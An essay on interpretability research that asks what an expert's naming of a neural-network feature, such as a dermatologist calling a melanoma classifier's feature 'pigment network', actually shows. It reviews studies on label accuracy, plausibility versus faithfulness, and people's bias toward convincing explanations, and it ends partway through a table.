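# What an expert's recognition of a learned feature proves about a model

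## What does it mean to say that an expert recognized a learned feature?

A neural network learns its task from examples. Its designers choose the architecture and the training procedure, but nobody specifies what the network should detect in a photograph or a sentence. Training produces millions or billions of numbers with no explanation of what they represent. Interpretability researchers try to work that out. They often isolate a pattern inside the network, called a learned feature, and show it to an expert, such as a radiologist for a network trained on chest X-rays or a linguist for one trained on text. When the expert can name the pattern, researchers often conclude that the network has learned the thing named.

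Suppose a classifier uses a magnified photograph of a mole to estimate how likely the mole is to be melanoma, a cancer of the skin's pigment cells. A researcher picks one of the classifier's features, ranks several thousand photographs by how strongly the feature responds to each, and shows the top nine to a dermatologist. All nine show a mesh of thin brown lines on a paler brown background. The dermatologist almost immediately calls it "pigment network." The researcher labels the feature with that term and writes in the paper that the model has learned pigment network.

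She is naming a real structure in the skin, unrelated to the network in the computer. *Dermoscopic Criteria, Histopathological Correlates and Genetic Findings of Thin Melanoma* (Massone, Hofman-Wellenhof and colleagues, 2021) traces the brown lines to elongated, heavily pigmented ridges on the underside of the epidermis, and the holes of the mesh to the bumps of dermis between them. An even network with thin lines suggests a benign mole, while one whose lines vary in thickness and color suggests melanoma. But when the two words are written beside a feature's number, they could describe the nine photographs, the feature, or the way the classifier reaches its score.

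### What the feature might be

The simplest candidate for a learned feature is a unit, meaning a single neuron or channel. For each photograph, every layer of the classifier produces a list of numbers, its activations, and a unit is one place in that list. Many units are inconvenient to study because they respond to more than one thing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu, et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes neurons that respond strongly to several concepts with no apparent connection. A leading hypothesis is that networks represent more features than they have units, so features have to share units. Researchers therefore also look for directions, which are fixed mixtures of many units, and measure how far a layer's activations point along one.

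A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds such directions in bulk. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x ≈ Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ + b

Here x is the list of activations for one image. Each dⱼ is a direction, the same for every image; zⱼ is the amount of that direction used to reconstruct this image, which is zero for most j; and b is a constant offset. A latent is one dictionary entry, with its direction and its amount. *SCALE* (2026), a paper on explaining predictions from cancer slides, uses an autoencoder that takes in 1,536 numbers per tile of tissue and has 12,288 latents. Training minimizes the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total of the z's, and the penalty drives most of them to zero. The paper treats each latent as a "candidate morphological concept", and "candidate" is the right word because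 nothing in the training objective refers to morphology or to what a classifier might later do with the activations.

It matters whether the expert looks at units or latents, because a latent often doesn't closely match any single unit. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) compared a sample of latents from Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the latents, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

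Experts are shown two other things that are called learned features. One is a cluster, a group of images or image patches whose activations lie close together. The other is a highlighted region of a single photograph. This region is part of the input rather than the network, but people ask the same question about it and draw the same conclusion from the answer.

Calling something a "feature" can already imply that the network's behavior depends on it. Barez and colleagues reserve the word for a structure whose activation both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it, so under their definition, anyone who refers to "the pigment-network feature" is making that causal claim. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the word for any subspace of the activations and leave it to further evidence whether the subspace means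 anything. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses it for a unit of the autoencoder. It is safer to start with a weaker definition, in which a learned feature is a pattern inside a trained network that somebody proposes, perhaps wrongly, as something the network detects.

### How it reaches the expert's eye

An expert cannot see a direction in a 1,536-dimensional space, so they always judge pictures that stand in for it. These are usually top-activating examples, such as the nine photographs in the melanoma scene. They are real images, but they come from only one extreme of the feature's range. An algorithm can also synthesize a picture by adjusting its pixels until the feature responds strongly, and the expert then tries to identify what it shows.

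A saliency map is a heatmap meant to show which parts of an input influenced the output. In one common version, as Barez and colleagues explain, the software works backward from the output to estimate how sensitive the prediction is to each pixel. Such a map can mark the left edge of a mole as influential, but it doesn't show whether the pigment, the border or a stray hair was responsible, so the expert supplies that interpretation.

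A counterfactual image is a generated variant of a photograph, altered so that the classifier's output changes. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a study of retinal scans, aims for minimal, realistic changes. Its algorithm turns a healthy retina into a diseased one by adding lesions and leaving the vessels and optic disc unchanged. The expert compares the two versions and names the difference. Of these displays, the counterfactual pair has the closest link to the classifier's decision, a link that top-activating examples lack, because the output changed between the two images.

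### Five claims in one sentence

"The model has learned pigment network" can mean any of the following.

1. The examples shown share the property: all nine photographs contain a pigment network.
2. The label predicts the feature's response to new images.
3. The activations encode the property, so that someone could read off from them whether a lesion has a pigment network.
4. The model uses the property: its melanoma score depends on it.
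5. The property matters to the disease.

The dermatologist's two words, spoken over nine photographs, support the claim about the photographs. Everything else needs evidence she did not have.

Suppose the feature responds to any fine dark lines that cross. In a collection made up mostly of moles, the nine strongest cases could well all be pigment networks. She described those nine images perfectly, but her label is wrong for images further down the ranking that show crossed body hairs or the tick marks of a ruler. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a description as a hypothesis about the feature's behavior, to test on unseen examples and on hard negatives, which are inputs that resemble the property without having it. It counts a label based only on selected activating examples as weak evidence.

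A label can pass a test on new images and still miss what the activations encode. For example, a feature might respond to medium brown in a clinic's archive where nearly all the medium-brown moles have a pigment network and nearly all the others lack one. The label "pigment network" would then predict the feature's response on a thousand new photographs from that archive. But the feature would respond equally to two equally brown moles even if only one had the network, because it encodes color.

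Researchers often test for encoding by training a probe, a small model that predicts the property from the activations. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by John Hewitt and Percy Liang in which probes fit randomly assigned labels, so a high score may partly reflect what the probe memorized. The five claims also don't strictly build on one another. The classifier might encode pigment network along some other direction even if the label on this feature is wrong.

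A model can encode a property without using it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) found that ten sparse features were enough to recover 87.8% of the performance that a medical image model's full activations gave on later tasks. That is good evidence that the activations contain clinically useful information, but not that a given classifier built on them uses it. The melanoma classifier could clearly encode the pigment network in its middle layers, because its early training taught it all kinds of textures, and still compute its score from a shortcut such as a surgeon's ink mark beside the mole. According to Joshi and colleagues, Yanai Elazar and colleagues found in 2021 that how easily a probe extracts a property from a language model does not correlate with the property's importance to the model's task.

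To find out whether the classifier uses the feature, someone has to change the feature and watch the score. Ablation removes the feature's contribution, by setting it to zero or to its average over the dataset. Write h for the activations (the x of the earlier equation) and F for everything the classifier does from that layer onward, ending in the melanoma score. The ablation effect is

E[F(h)] − E[F(h without feature j)]

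where E is the average over a set of images. For an SAE latent set to zero, "h without feature j" is h − zⱼdⱼ. One term goes, and the rest stays as it was, including whatever part of h the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. A result near zero deserves a second look before anyone declares the feature idle. If even networks pull the score down and irregular ones push it up, the average can hide both effects.

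Steering instead adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations, to see how the output changes. Patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates patching with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter overwrites some of the model's activations with those saved from "The Louvre is in" and checks whether the answer moves from Rome toward Paris. In the melanoma case, the two inputs would be a mole with a pigment network and a similar mole without one.

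Even a feature that passes all these tests may have little to do with melanoma. In *Super-High Magnification Dermoscopy in 190 Clinically Atypical Pigmented Lesions* (Cinotti, Cioppa and colleagues, 2023), three dermatologists assessed 73 melanomas and 117 benign lesions.

| Finding at ordinary (×20) magnification | Benign lesions | Melanomas |
|---|---|---|
| Network as the general pattern | 57.3% | 56.2% |
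| Atypical pigment network | 48.7% | 80.8% |

Networks of any kind were equally common in both groups, but atypical networks were much more frequent in melanoma. A classifier whose score depended only on whether a network was present would therefore be using a real structure that dermatologists can name, but one that was almost useless for distinguishing these lesions. All the lesions were suspicious enough to need removal or follow-up, so the figures may differ for ordinary moles. Still, the case shows that it can matter a great deal whether a network is atypical, which the dermatologist in the scene did not say and was not asked to say.

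### Convincing and accurate explanations

Researchers now commonly describe this gap with two terms from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). Plausibility is how convincing an interpretation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other. In their worst-case example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and takes that explanation for the model's reasoning.

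Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human judgment of an explanation's quality measures only plausibility and should play no part in evaluating faithfulness. In their view, people cannot tell whether an interpretation is faithful, since "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". This is slightly overstated. A dermatologist who sees the results of an ablation can form a sensible view of whether "pigment network" describes what the classifier does, though she can't judge this from how good the pictures look. Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness graded by degree, because any explanation short enough to be useful loses something and would therefore fail a yes-or-no test.

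Bernease Herman described part of the problem earlier in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017). She separates descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as their form allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some of that match to suit the user's knowledge and preferences. Users better understand and trust models that fit their expectations. So if researchers score explanation methods by how users respond, then past a certain point they reward agreement with what the user already believes, even when that belief is mistaken. Herman argues that publication makes this worse, because the methods that score best get published and other researchers imitate them, possibly without knowing which quality earned the score.

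Researchers often judge explanation methods by plausibility. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin and colleagues, 2023; XAI is explainable AI) cites a review of 312 papers that each proposed a new explanation method. Of the 181 with at least one quantitative evaluation, 68 used plausibility, which made it the most popular of twelve criteria. Jin and colleagues recommend against evaluating or optimizing explanation methods for plausibility, even when the methods already represent the model fairly truthfully. A model makes mistakes, and a method tuned to look convincing will produce convincing explanations for those mistakes too. And if a person and a machine decide differently, the person's explanation is not the right answer for the machine's.

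Some dermatology papers treat an explanation's plausibility to experts as evidence that it is faithful to the model. *Explainable AI framework for skin lesion imaging based cancer detection* reports that dermatologists judged 89.4% of the pixels with the highest attribution scores to represent clinically meaningful criteria, such as asymmetry and irregular borders. It concludes that the classifier attended to medical characteristics "rather than spurious correlations". But the highlighted pixels lay largely in the dark centers of malignant lesions, where a dermatologist will find something clinically meaningful almost regardless of what the classifier computed. *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques* similarly treats agreement between heatmaps and the features dermatologists use as a sign of trustworthy output.

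Plausibility can still be useful. Jin and colleagues would keep it as an intermediate step toward something a user needs, such as checking a decision or detecting bias, provided that plausible explanations go with good decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights, even though every one would be false as an account of the model. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images, and explanations in their own professional terms raised their balanced accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over the same kind of help without explanations. This result is about the dermatologists' performance and would stand even if the explanations described the AI system badly.

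### Why researchers ask experts at all

Ablating numbered features without consulting a dermatologist would show which features affect the classifier's output, but not whether the classifier is any good. If removing feature 4,117 lowers the melanoma score, the feature might represent a diagnostic sign or a smear of ultrasound gel. Someone who knows what skin looks like under magnification has to look to tell which it is.

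The case for needing an expert is strongest with artefacts. Nakka (2025), in *Mammo-SAE*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a mammogram model. Some latents responded in regions annotated as a mass or a suspicious calcification, and others exposed confounding factors in the model's decisions. According to *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (2026), earlier work in pathology also found some sparse features associated with tissue structure and others associated with technical variation. A difference in staining can look like biology to an engineer. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited medical image classifiers by using a generative model to alter the images and having physicians interpret the alterations. The Allen School's *More than skin deep*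 (2024), a university account of that project, describes the aim as finding which clinically significant factors drive the predictions and where the classifiers fall short.

An expert can also usefully say that she has never seen a feature before, which a layman can't. A feature she doesn't recognize may still be meaningful. Barez and colleagues count human interpretability as a property that only some of a network's concepts have, and Joshi and colleagues expect that some structure will need new words. An unfamiliar pattern might be noise, or it might be a clinical sign that dermatologists have not yet described, and it takes someone who knows the described signs to raise the second possibility.

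A name also gives the experimenter something definite to test. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats the features that an autoencoder finds as hypotheses that need testing in controlled experiments. "Pigment network" is a good hypothesis because a researcher can collect moles of the same color with and without the mesh, sort the meshes into even and irregular ones, and check whether removing the feature changes the melanoma score.

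## How does a feature get its name, and how well does the name fit?

After training, a feature, such as a unit or an SAE latent, has only an index number. To name it, researchers usually run a large collection of text or images through the network and keep the inputs that activate the feature most strongly. A person or a language model then writes a label describing what these top-activating examples have in common. Finally, a judge, now usually a language model, sees only the label and tries to predict which other inputs activate the feature. More accurate predictions give the label a higher score.

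Language models now do most of this work because the dictionaries are too large for people to go through. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 16,384 latents from Google's model Gemma-2-9b, each with descriptions from three language models. One of their scores, detection, measures how well a judge sorts texts into those that activate the feature and those that don't. Another, fuzzing, measures how well the judge can tell whether the words marked in a text are the activating ones or random ones.

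Every step in naming a feature favors a neat name. The labeller sees only the examples that activate the feature most strongly, all from one dataset and usually without near-misses for comparison, and can stop at the first theme that fits.

### Twenty out of twenty

Suppose a biologist looks at the 20 examples that most strongly activate a feature in a language model, sees that all of them are strings of DNA bases, and labels the feature "DNA sequences". The corpus has a million tokens (words or pieces of words), of which 400 are DNA. The feature fires on 1,000 tokens, and 300 of those are DNA.

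Precision = 300 / 1,000 = 0.30

Recall = 300 / 400 = 0.75

Precision is the share of the feature's firings that are on DNA, and recall is the share of the DNA that makes it fire. The 700 firings that are not on DNA might be on serial numbers, stock tickers or other text in capital letters. The DNA label fits every example the biologist saw, but most of the feature's firings are on something else.

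Whether a test exposes this depends on the inputs it uses. A judge who predicts "fires" for DNA and "silent" for everything else would do about this well:

| Test inputs | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| The 20 top examples and 20 random tokens | 100% |
| 20 random firings of the feature and 20 random tokens | 65% |
| Every token in the corpus | 99.92% |

The first test is trivial because the top examples are all DNA and random tokens almost never are. Across the whole corpus, the label and the feature disagree on only 800 tokens in a million, because both are nearly always absent. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) warns that mean accuracy can mislead for this reason, and reports F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For this label and feature, F1 is 0.43.

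### What people learn from the strongest examples

People do learn something about a unit from its top examples. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), using 767 units from nine image networks and more than 1,900 online participants. Each participant saw nine images that activated a unit very strongly and nine from the opposite extreme, then picked which of two new images activated it more. When the examples were photographs, participants were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

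But the two new images also came from the extremes of the unit's activations. For two of the networks, the experimenters repeated the test with new images from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles and kept the same examples. Accuracy fell sharply at the 99th percentile and continued to fall at the lower ones. Units that people found easy in the original test were not reliably easy in the harder ones. Accuracy might have fallen because the milder images trigger a separate behavior that the examples were never meant to explain. The experimenters looked for signs of this and found that activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, which makes a separate behavior less likely but doesn't rule it out.

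Participants did worse when the examples were synthesized images. This is a little surprising, because a photograph that excites a feather detector also contains a beak and some sky, and synthesized images are meant to leave those out. If they do, people who have seen them should know which part of a photograph matters to the unit.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues had already tested that idea directly. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square covering a different part. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more.

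| Examples shown beforehand | Online participants | Two of the experimenters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 62% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Synthesized images | 67% | 69% |

People who had seen no examples were right 60% of the time, and always choosing the copy that left the main object visible gave 63%. Seeing examples raised accuracy by only about seven points, and even the people who had designed the task did little better. So someone who can say what nine pictures have in common may still be unable to say which part of a tenth picture activates the unit.

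### The same neuron in another dataset

The theme of the top examples can also depend on the collection they come from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined which sentences activated individual neurons in the final layer of BERT, a Google language model. The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences began with dates and described events, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the top sentences from novels, characters took things out of coats, pockets and briefcases. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have found a name that fit its examples well.

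The full experiment used 624,712 sentences from four collections. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and in only 14% of the sets of random sentences, so they weren't imagining themes. (Directions picked at random gave patterns about as often as neurons did.) But each neuron averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

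Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by how BERT arranges sentences. Each collection occupies its own region of the space of activations, and sentences close together in that space tend to be about similar things. The Quora questions farthest along neuron 221's axis may therefore share a subject because they are neighbors, whatever the neuron encodes. But for 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose in all four collections, which is rare but well above chance. You can't tell from the top ten sentences in one collection whether a neuron's pattern holds in the others.

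### Missing near-misses

Within a single dataset, a label can still go wrong if two things usually appear together. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, give the example of a unit that responds to cartons but may end up with the name "cat", because cats like to sit in cartons and the top photographs are full of them. Their remedy is to pair each top image x⁺ with a near-miss x⁻:

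x⁻ = the image most similar to x⁺ among those with a(x) < μ

Here a(x) is the unit's response to an image and μ is its average response, so the near-miss looks much like the original but the unit responds fairly weakly to it. A cat on a sofa could serve as a near-miss. The labelling model then describes what the top images have that the near-misses lack. This gave more specific and more accurate labels, including in a melanoma case study. Under this method, the dermatologist who recognized pigment network would look at nine equally brown moles without the mesh before naming anything.

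Leaving near-misses out of the scoring does as much damage. In 2023 OpenAI published labels that GPT-4 had written for some 300,000 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, each with a score for how well GPT-4 could use the label to simulate the neuron's activations. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, show why a wrong label could score perfectly. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". The score used ten texts, five top-activating and five random. If a fraction p of the corpus contains "2001", the chance that the five random texts include even one such case is

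1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

when p is small. If one text in 10,000 mentions 2001, the test will miss the error about 1,999 times in 2,000.

Huang and colleagues therefore sampled 300 neurons from those with scores of 0.8 or more and wrote test sentences around words that fit each label. They also searched a large corpus for whatever else activated each neuron. One neuron labelled "days of the week" did not activate on "Thursday", but did activate on a word in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Huang and colleagues treat the label as the predictor and the neuron as the truth, which swaps precision and recall compared with the DNA example. Although these were the labels with the best scores, their average precision was 0.64 and their average recall 0.50. The neurons did not activate on about a third of the test inputs that fit their labels, and about half the inputs that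 activated them did not fit. The labels still had some predictive value, with an average F1 of 0.56, compared with zero for labels shuffled among neurons.

Labels are still often tested against easy negatives, which are examples clearly unrelated to the label. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) scores labels on ten top-activating tokens and fifteen random ones. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) has a language model write the sentences that should leave the unit inactive, and instructs it to make them "completely unrelated to the feature". Such a test would show whether a unit labelled "DNA sequences" stays inactive on a soup recipe, but not whether it also responds to serial numbers.

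A feature can also fail to activate on inputs that its label covers. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model examples that activated a latent, had it write ten similar texts and counted how many of those also activated the latent. The test doesn't use the label, so a bad label can't cause a failure. Of 1,347 latents whose labels had scored at least 0.9, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of those on a fifth or fewer. Human raters, who did not know which texts were which, judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, almost the same as the 83% for further real examples. Still, 94% of the 1,347 latents activated on more than half of the new texts, which is a decent record for the labels. However, the study excluded most latents beforehand, for instance because they activated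 too rarely, and may have kept the simpler ones.

Kim and colleagues describe a latent that fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own latent. A reader would not guess this exception from the top examples. One of the study's experts found it by reading the two latents' examples side by side.

A label can fit imperfectly in ways that the person writing it cannot see. *This Looks Like That* (2018) introduced ProtoPNet, an image classifier that compares parts of a new image with stored patches of training images, called prototypes, and shows the user which patch matched. The paper states that the patches nearest to a prototype generally all "bear the same semantic concept", such as the head of a black-footed albatross. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021), Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues altered photographs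 of birds with noise too faint for people to see. A prototype of a bird's head then matched the bird's stomach, with an even higher similarity score in one example, and the classifier still named the right species.

That noise was designed to fool the network, so it is weak evidence about how the network treats ordinary photographs. Their other experiment is more worrying because the problem it created could easily arise when training images come from different sources. They compressed the training images of 100 of the 200 bird species as low-quality JPEG files. At test time, an uncompressed photograph of one of these birds looked almost the same to a person as its compressed copy, but the network scored it as much less similar to the prototype. The network had learned to rely partly on compression artefacts. An ornithologist shown the prototype and the matching patch would call both "head"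 and would be right about the pictures, but the display would give her no reason to suspect that compression affected the match.

### One name, a hundred features

A label can also fit because it is vague. Huang and colleagues note that more than 30% of GPT-4's labels contain "related to". For example, the label "mentions of pizza and related food items" might cover mozzarella, or all Italian food, and no test can prove it wrong until somebody decides which.

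Short, accurate labels can also fail to distinguish one feature from another. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examines 722 features that an expert had labelled by hand, from two language models. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% shared a label with at least one other feature. The expert labelled 101 features in 18 layers "plural nouns". According to the expert's notes, some of these fired in algebra, some in scientific writing, and one "mainly in PPs [prepositional phrases], object position", though the expert commented that this last pattern might be spurious.

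McCann points out that the usual scores can't detect this. If two features fire on the same test texts and have the same label, the label gets the same score for both, however high, and the score gives no hint that the other feature exists. So "the model uses its plural-noun feature" may refer to any of a hundred things. How much this matters depends on the case. A network may well carry the same information through many layers, and then a shared name is just correct. The 82.1% also comes from a collection with many features from the same corner of grammar, so it is a poor estimate for a whole dictionary. (Some of the labels, such as "promotes singular verbs", describe a feature's effect on the output, which needs a different test.)

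At the other extreme, some features fit no description but still get names. Kim and colleagues asked three interpretability researchers to each judge the descriptions of about a hundred of the team's 16,384 latents by hand, then used a classifier to extend those judgments to the rest. They estimated that between 45% and 51% of the latents had a good description, but this is rough because the classifier's judgments were much less reliable than the researchers' own. All three researchers found that the most common failure was a latent whose examples had no coherent pattern.

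They then compared the experts with a rule based only on numerical scores, using 233 latents that one of the study's authors had labelled separately after consulting a language model's reasoning. The rule passed 58% of the incoherent latents as well explained and correctly flagged 10% of them, while the experts flagged 67% to 87%. These labels are one person's judgment, and the sample includes many hard cases. Even so, the experts, who looked at the examples, caught many incoherent latents that the rule had passed.

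Suggested descriptions could still influence the experts. One expert read them before the examples. For one latent, this expert rejected the suggestion "missing" after finding few matches, then accepted it after noticing phrases like "citation omitted". The same expert reversed two other judgments in the same way. The other two experts read the examples first and did not have this problem. Three reversals by one person are weak evidence, but Kim and colleagues take them as a reason to show the examples before any suggested name.

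### What a good label must do

A good label predicts how the feature responds to inputs that weren't used to write the label, including moderate responses and hard negatives. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) comes close to such a test. The labelling model is given up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the feature's active range. The test uses different articles, with up to 50 activating examples from across the range and 50 random inactive ones. A harder version draws its negatives from texts where a feature with a similar direction fires and this one doesn't. Two language models write the labels, and each tests the labels the other wrote.

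McCann proposes a stricter form of the same idea. A judge reads the label for a feature f and compares two texts, one where f fires but a similar feature g does not, and one where the reverse is true. The judge should rate the first text as the better match. If the label is "plural nouns" and fits both features, the judge will be right about half the time, however well the label did on random text.

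For images, researchers can create the near-misses. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, built pairs of synthetic images that differ in only one attribute and checked whether changing the attribute also changed the latent matched to it. They found that a larger dictionary can weaken the match. *LINE* (2026) uses a generative model to erase the named object from a photograph. Erasing a volcano and a steam train reduced the activations of the units with those names to almost zero. This is good evidence for both names, although the generative model sometimes fails to remove the object or adds artefacts.

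A latent can also be named without examples. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds a latent's direction to a language model's activations and trains the model's later layers to describe it in words. This removes the bias toward top examples, but the description still needs the same test of whether it predicts when the latent fires.

Passing the test validates the description but does not show that the model uses the feature. Huang and colleagues tested that separately, by patching. In their illustration, the model is given the prompt "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron carries the concept of a year, giving it the value it had for "The year after 2000 is" should change the model's answer to 2001. They ran similar tests on GPT-2 XL, with tasks such as converting units, comparing numbers, changing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital. On most tasks, the neurons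 with the highest-scoring labels for a concept had about as much effect as neurons picked at random. Neurons whose activations closely tracked the concept had far more effect, so an accurate label is a useful guide to which neurons to test. But the effect required changing hundreds of neurons together, and Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron altered the model's answer.

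## Do experts see in a feature what they expect to see?

The expert who accepted the label "missing" after noticing phrases like "citation omitted" had looked for examples that fit. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* (Cinà, Fernandez-Llaneza and colleagues, 2023) cites the American Psychological Association's definition: "the tendency to gather evidence that confirms preexisting expectations", usually while ignoring evidence against them. In its example, a clinician diagnosing metabolic disorders with an AI system sees heatmaps that highlight fat in the liver. She recognizes fatty liver as a known metabolic condition, and may then assume that the model recognizes it too.

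Belief bias is the related tendency to judge an argument by how believable it is instead of by its logic. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) illustrates it with two arguments. If all cats are animals and no animals can fly, then no cats can fly. If all birds are animals and no animals can fly, then no birds can fly. Both are valid, but people call the one about birds invalid more often.

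The dermatologist who named pigment network was exposed to both biases. She knew that the classifier was for melanoma, so she had a short list of signs in mind. If she also knew which moles were cancerous, she could look for a sign that matched the diagnosis. The researcher showed her only the nine strongest images, so she saw none that could contradict her first idea. He or she also asked "What is this?", which presupposes that there is something to name, instead of "Is this anything?", which would have let her say no. Belief bias can then lead someone to conclude from her answer that the classifier relies on pigment network. That doesn't follow, but it is easy to accept because a dermatologist would hope for it in a good classifier.

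A classifier that detects melanoma well probably uses some of the signs that dermatologists use, so a dermatologist can reasonably expect to find them among its features. But if she would have said "pigment network" whatever the feature was, her answer adds no evidence to what she already believed.

### How much does a person's approval tell us?

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) measured how often people accept explanations of right and wrong predictions. They recruited 50 online participants for each test. In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird, a classifier's prediction and an explanation, and said whether they thought the prediction was correct. The species names were removed. GradCAM and BagNet explain a prediction with heatmaps, ProtoPNet with its stored patches, and ProtoTree with a decision tree built from such patches.

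| Explanation | Accepted when the prediction was right | Accepted when it was wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 1.08 |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 1.31 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 1.37 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 1.05 |

The ratio measures how informative a person's acceptance is, because by Bayes' rule

odds after acceptance = odds before × P(accept | right) / P(accept | wrong)

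If half of a model's predictions are right, the ones people accept after seeing a GradCAM heatmap are right about 52% of the time, so their approval is almost no evidence that a prediction is right.

Kim, Meister and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, which is plausible, but they had no group that saw predictions without explanations. People who simply tend to say yes would produce similar numbers. In a second task, participants saw explanations for four possible species and had to pick the correct one. With GradCAM, they were correct 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right, so the heatmaps contained useful information. When the classifier was wrong, they were correct 26.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

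These tasks measure trust in predictions rather than judgments about what a feature detects. The study came closer to measuring those judgments when it asked participants to rate how similar a stored patch looked to the part of the photograph that the model had compared with it. For ProtoTree, their ratings were almost unrelated to the model's own similarity scores, with a correlation of 0.06.

### Explanations with nothing in them

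Another way to measure the effect of expectation is to show people a meaningless explanation, like a placebo in a drug trial. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked 1,058 participants to guess a person's age from a photograph. Most groups also saw a model's guess, and some of these saw a heatmap with it. The "strong" heatmaps came from the model that made the guesses and tended to highlight the eyes and lines on the face. The "spurious" ones came from a different model, trained on photographs whose background brightness varied with the person's age. The "random" ones were blobs near the edge of the picture.

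Participants were asked afterwards whether the explanations were easy to understand and seemed reasonable, and the three groups gave average scores of 5.37, 5.05 and 4.71 out of 7. These scores are close to a direct judgment of the explanations, and blobs on the wallpaper scored only 0.66 points below the real heatmaps, which is rather alarming. But the question asked about two things at once, and all three groups saw guesses from the same fairly good model, which may have made the heatmaps look better. One participant wrote that the model did a poor job of recognizing the face "but the ages sound mostly correct". The type of heatmap had no significant effect on how accurately people guessed or how closely they followed the model.

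In Lai and Tan's *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2019), participants decided whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Those who saw the machine's verdict with a heatmap of the words that most influenced it followed the verdict 78.7% of the time. With randomly highlighted words, the figure was 73.4%, still significantly higher than with no highlighting. Most of the real heatmap's effect on trust may therefore come from the mere presence of highlighting, though the 5.3-point difference between real and random highlighting is also statistically significant. Telling participants that the machine was 50% accurate, no better than guessing, also increased trust.

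A placebo can also expose a flaw in the experiment. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) showed 796 people explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb prices and asked which model would be more accurate. People chose correctly 61.6% of the time when they saw explanations from SHAP, a popular method for scoring the importance of each input, and 54.8% of the time when they saw random importance scores as a placebo. SHAP's gain was therefore 6.8 points over the placebo, compared with 11.6 points over guessing. On one version of the data, people who saw random scores were right 60.2% of the time. Dinu and colleagues suspect that participants with nothing else to go on picked whichever model had the smaller error on the example in front of them, which would have been right six times out of ten on that version.

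### Explanations that contain the right words

The participants in Lakkaraju and Bastani's *How do I fool you?* (2020) were law students who knew at least something about bail decisions. When asked which facts about a defendant a bail model should and shouldn't use, they most often ruled out race and gender, and most often wanted past jail terms and missed court dates. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender but not past jail terms or missed court dates. Forty-one students each saw either the model's actual rules or one of three simplified explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

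| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates | Would deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | Yes | No | 9.1% |
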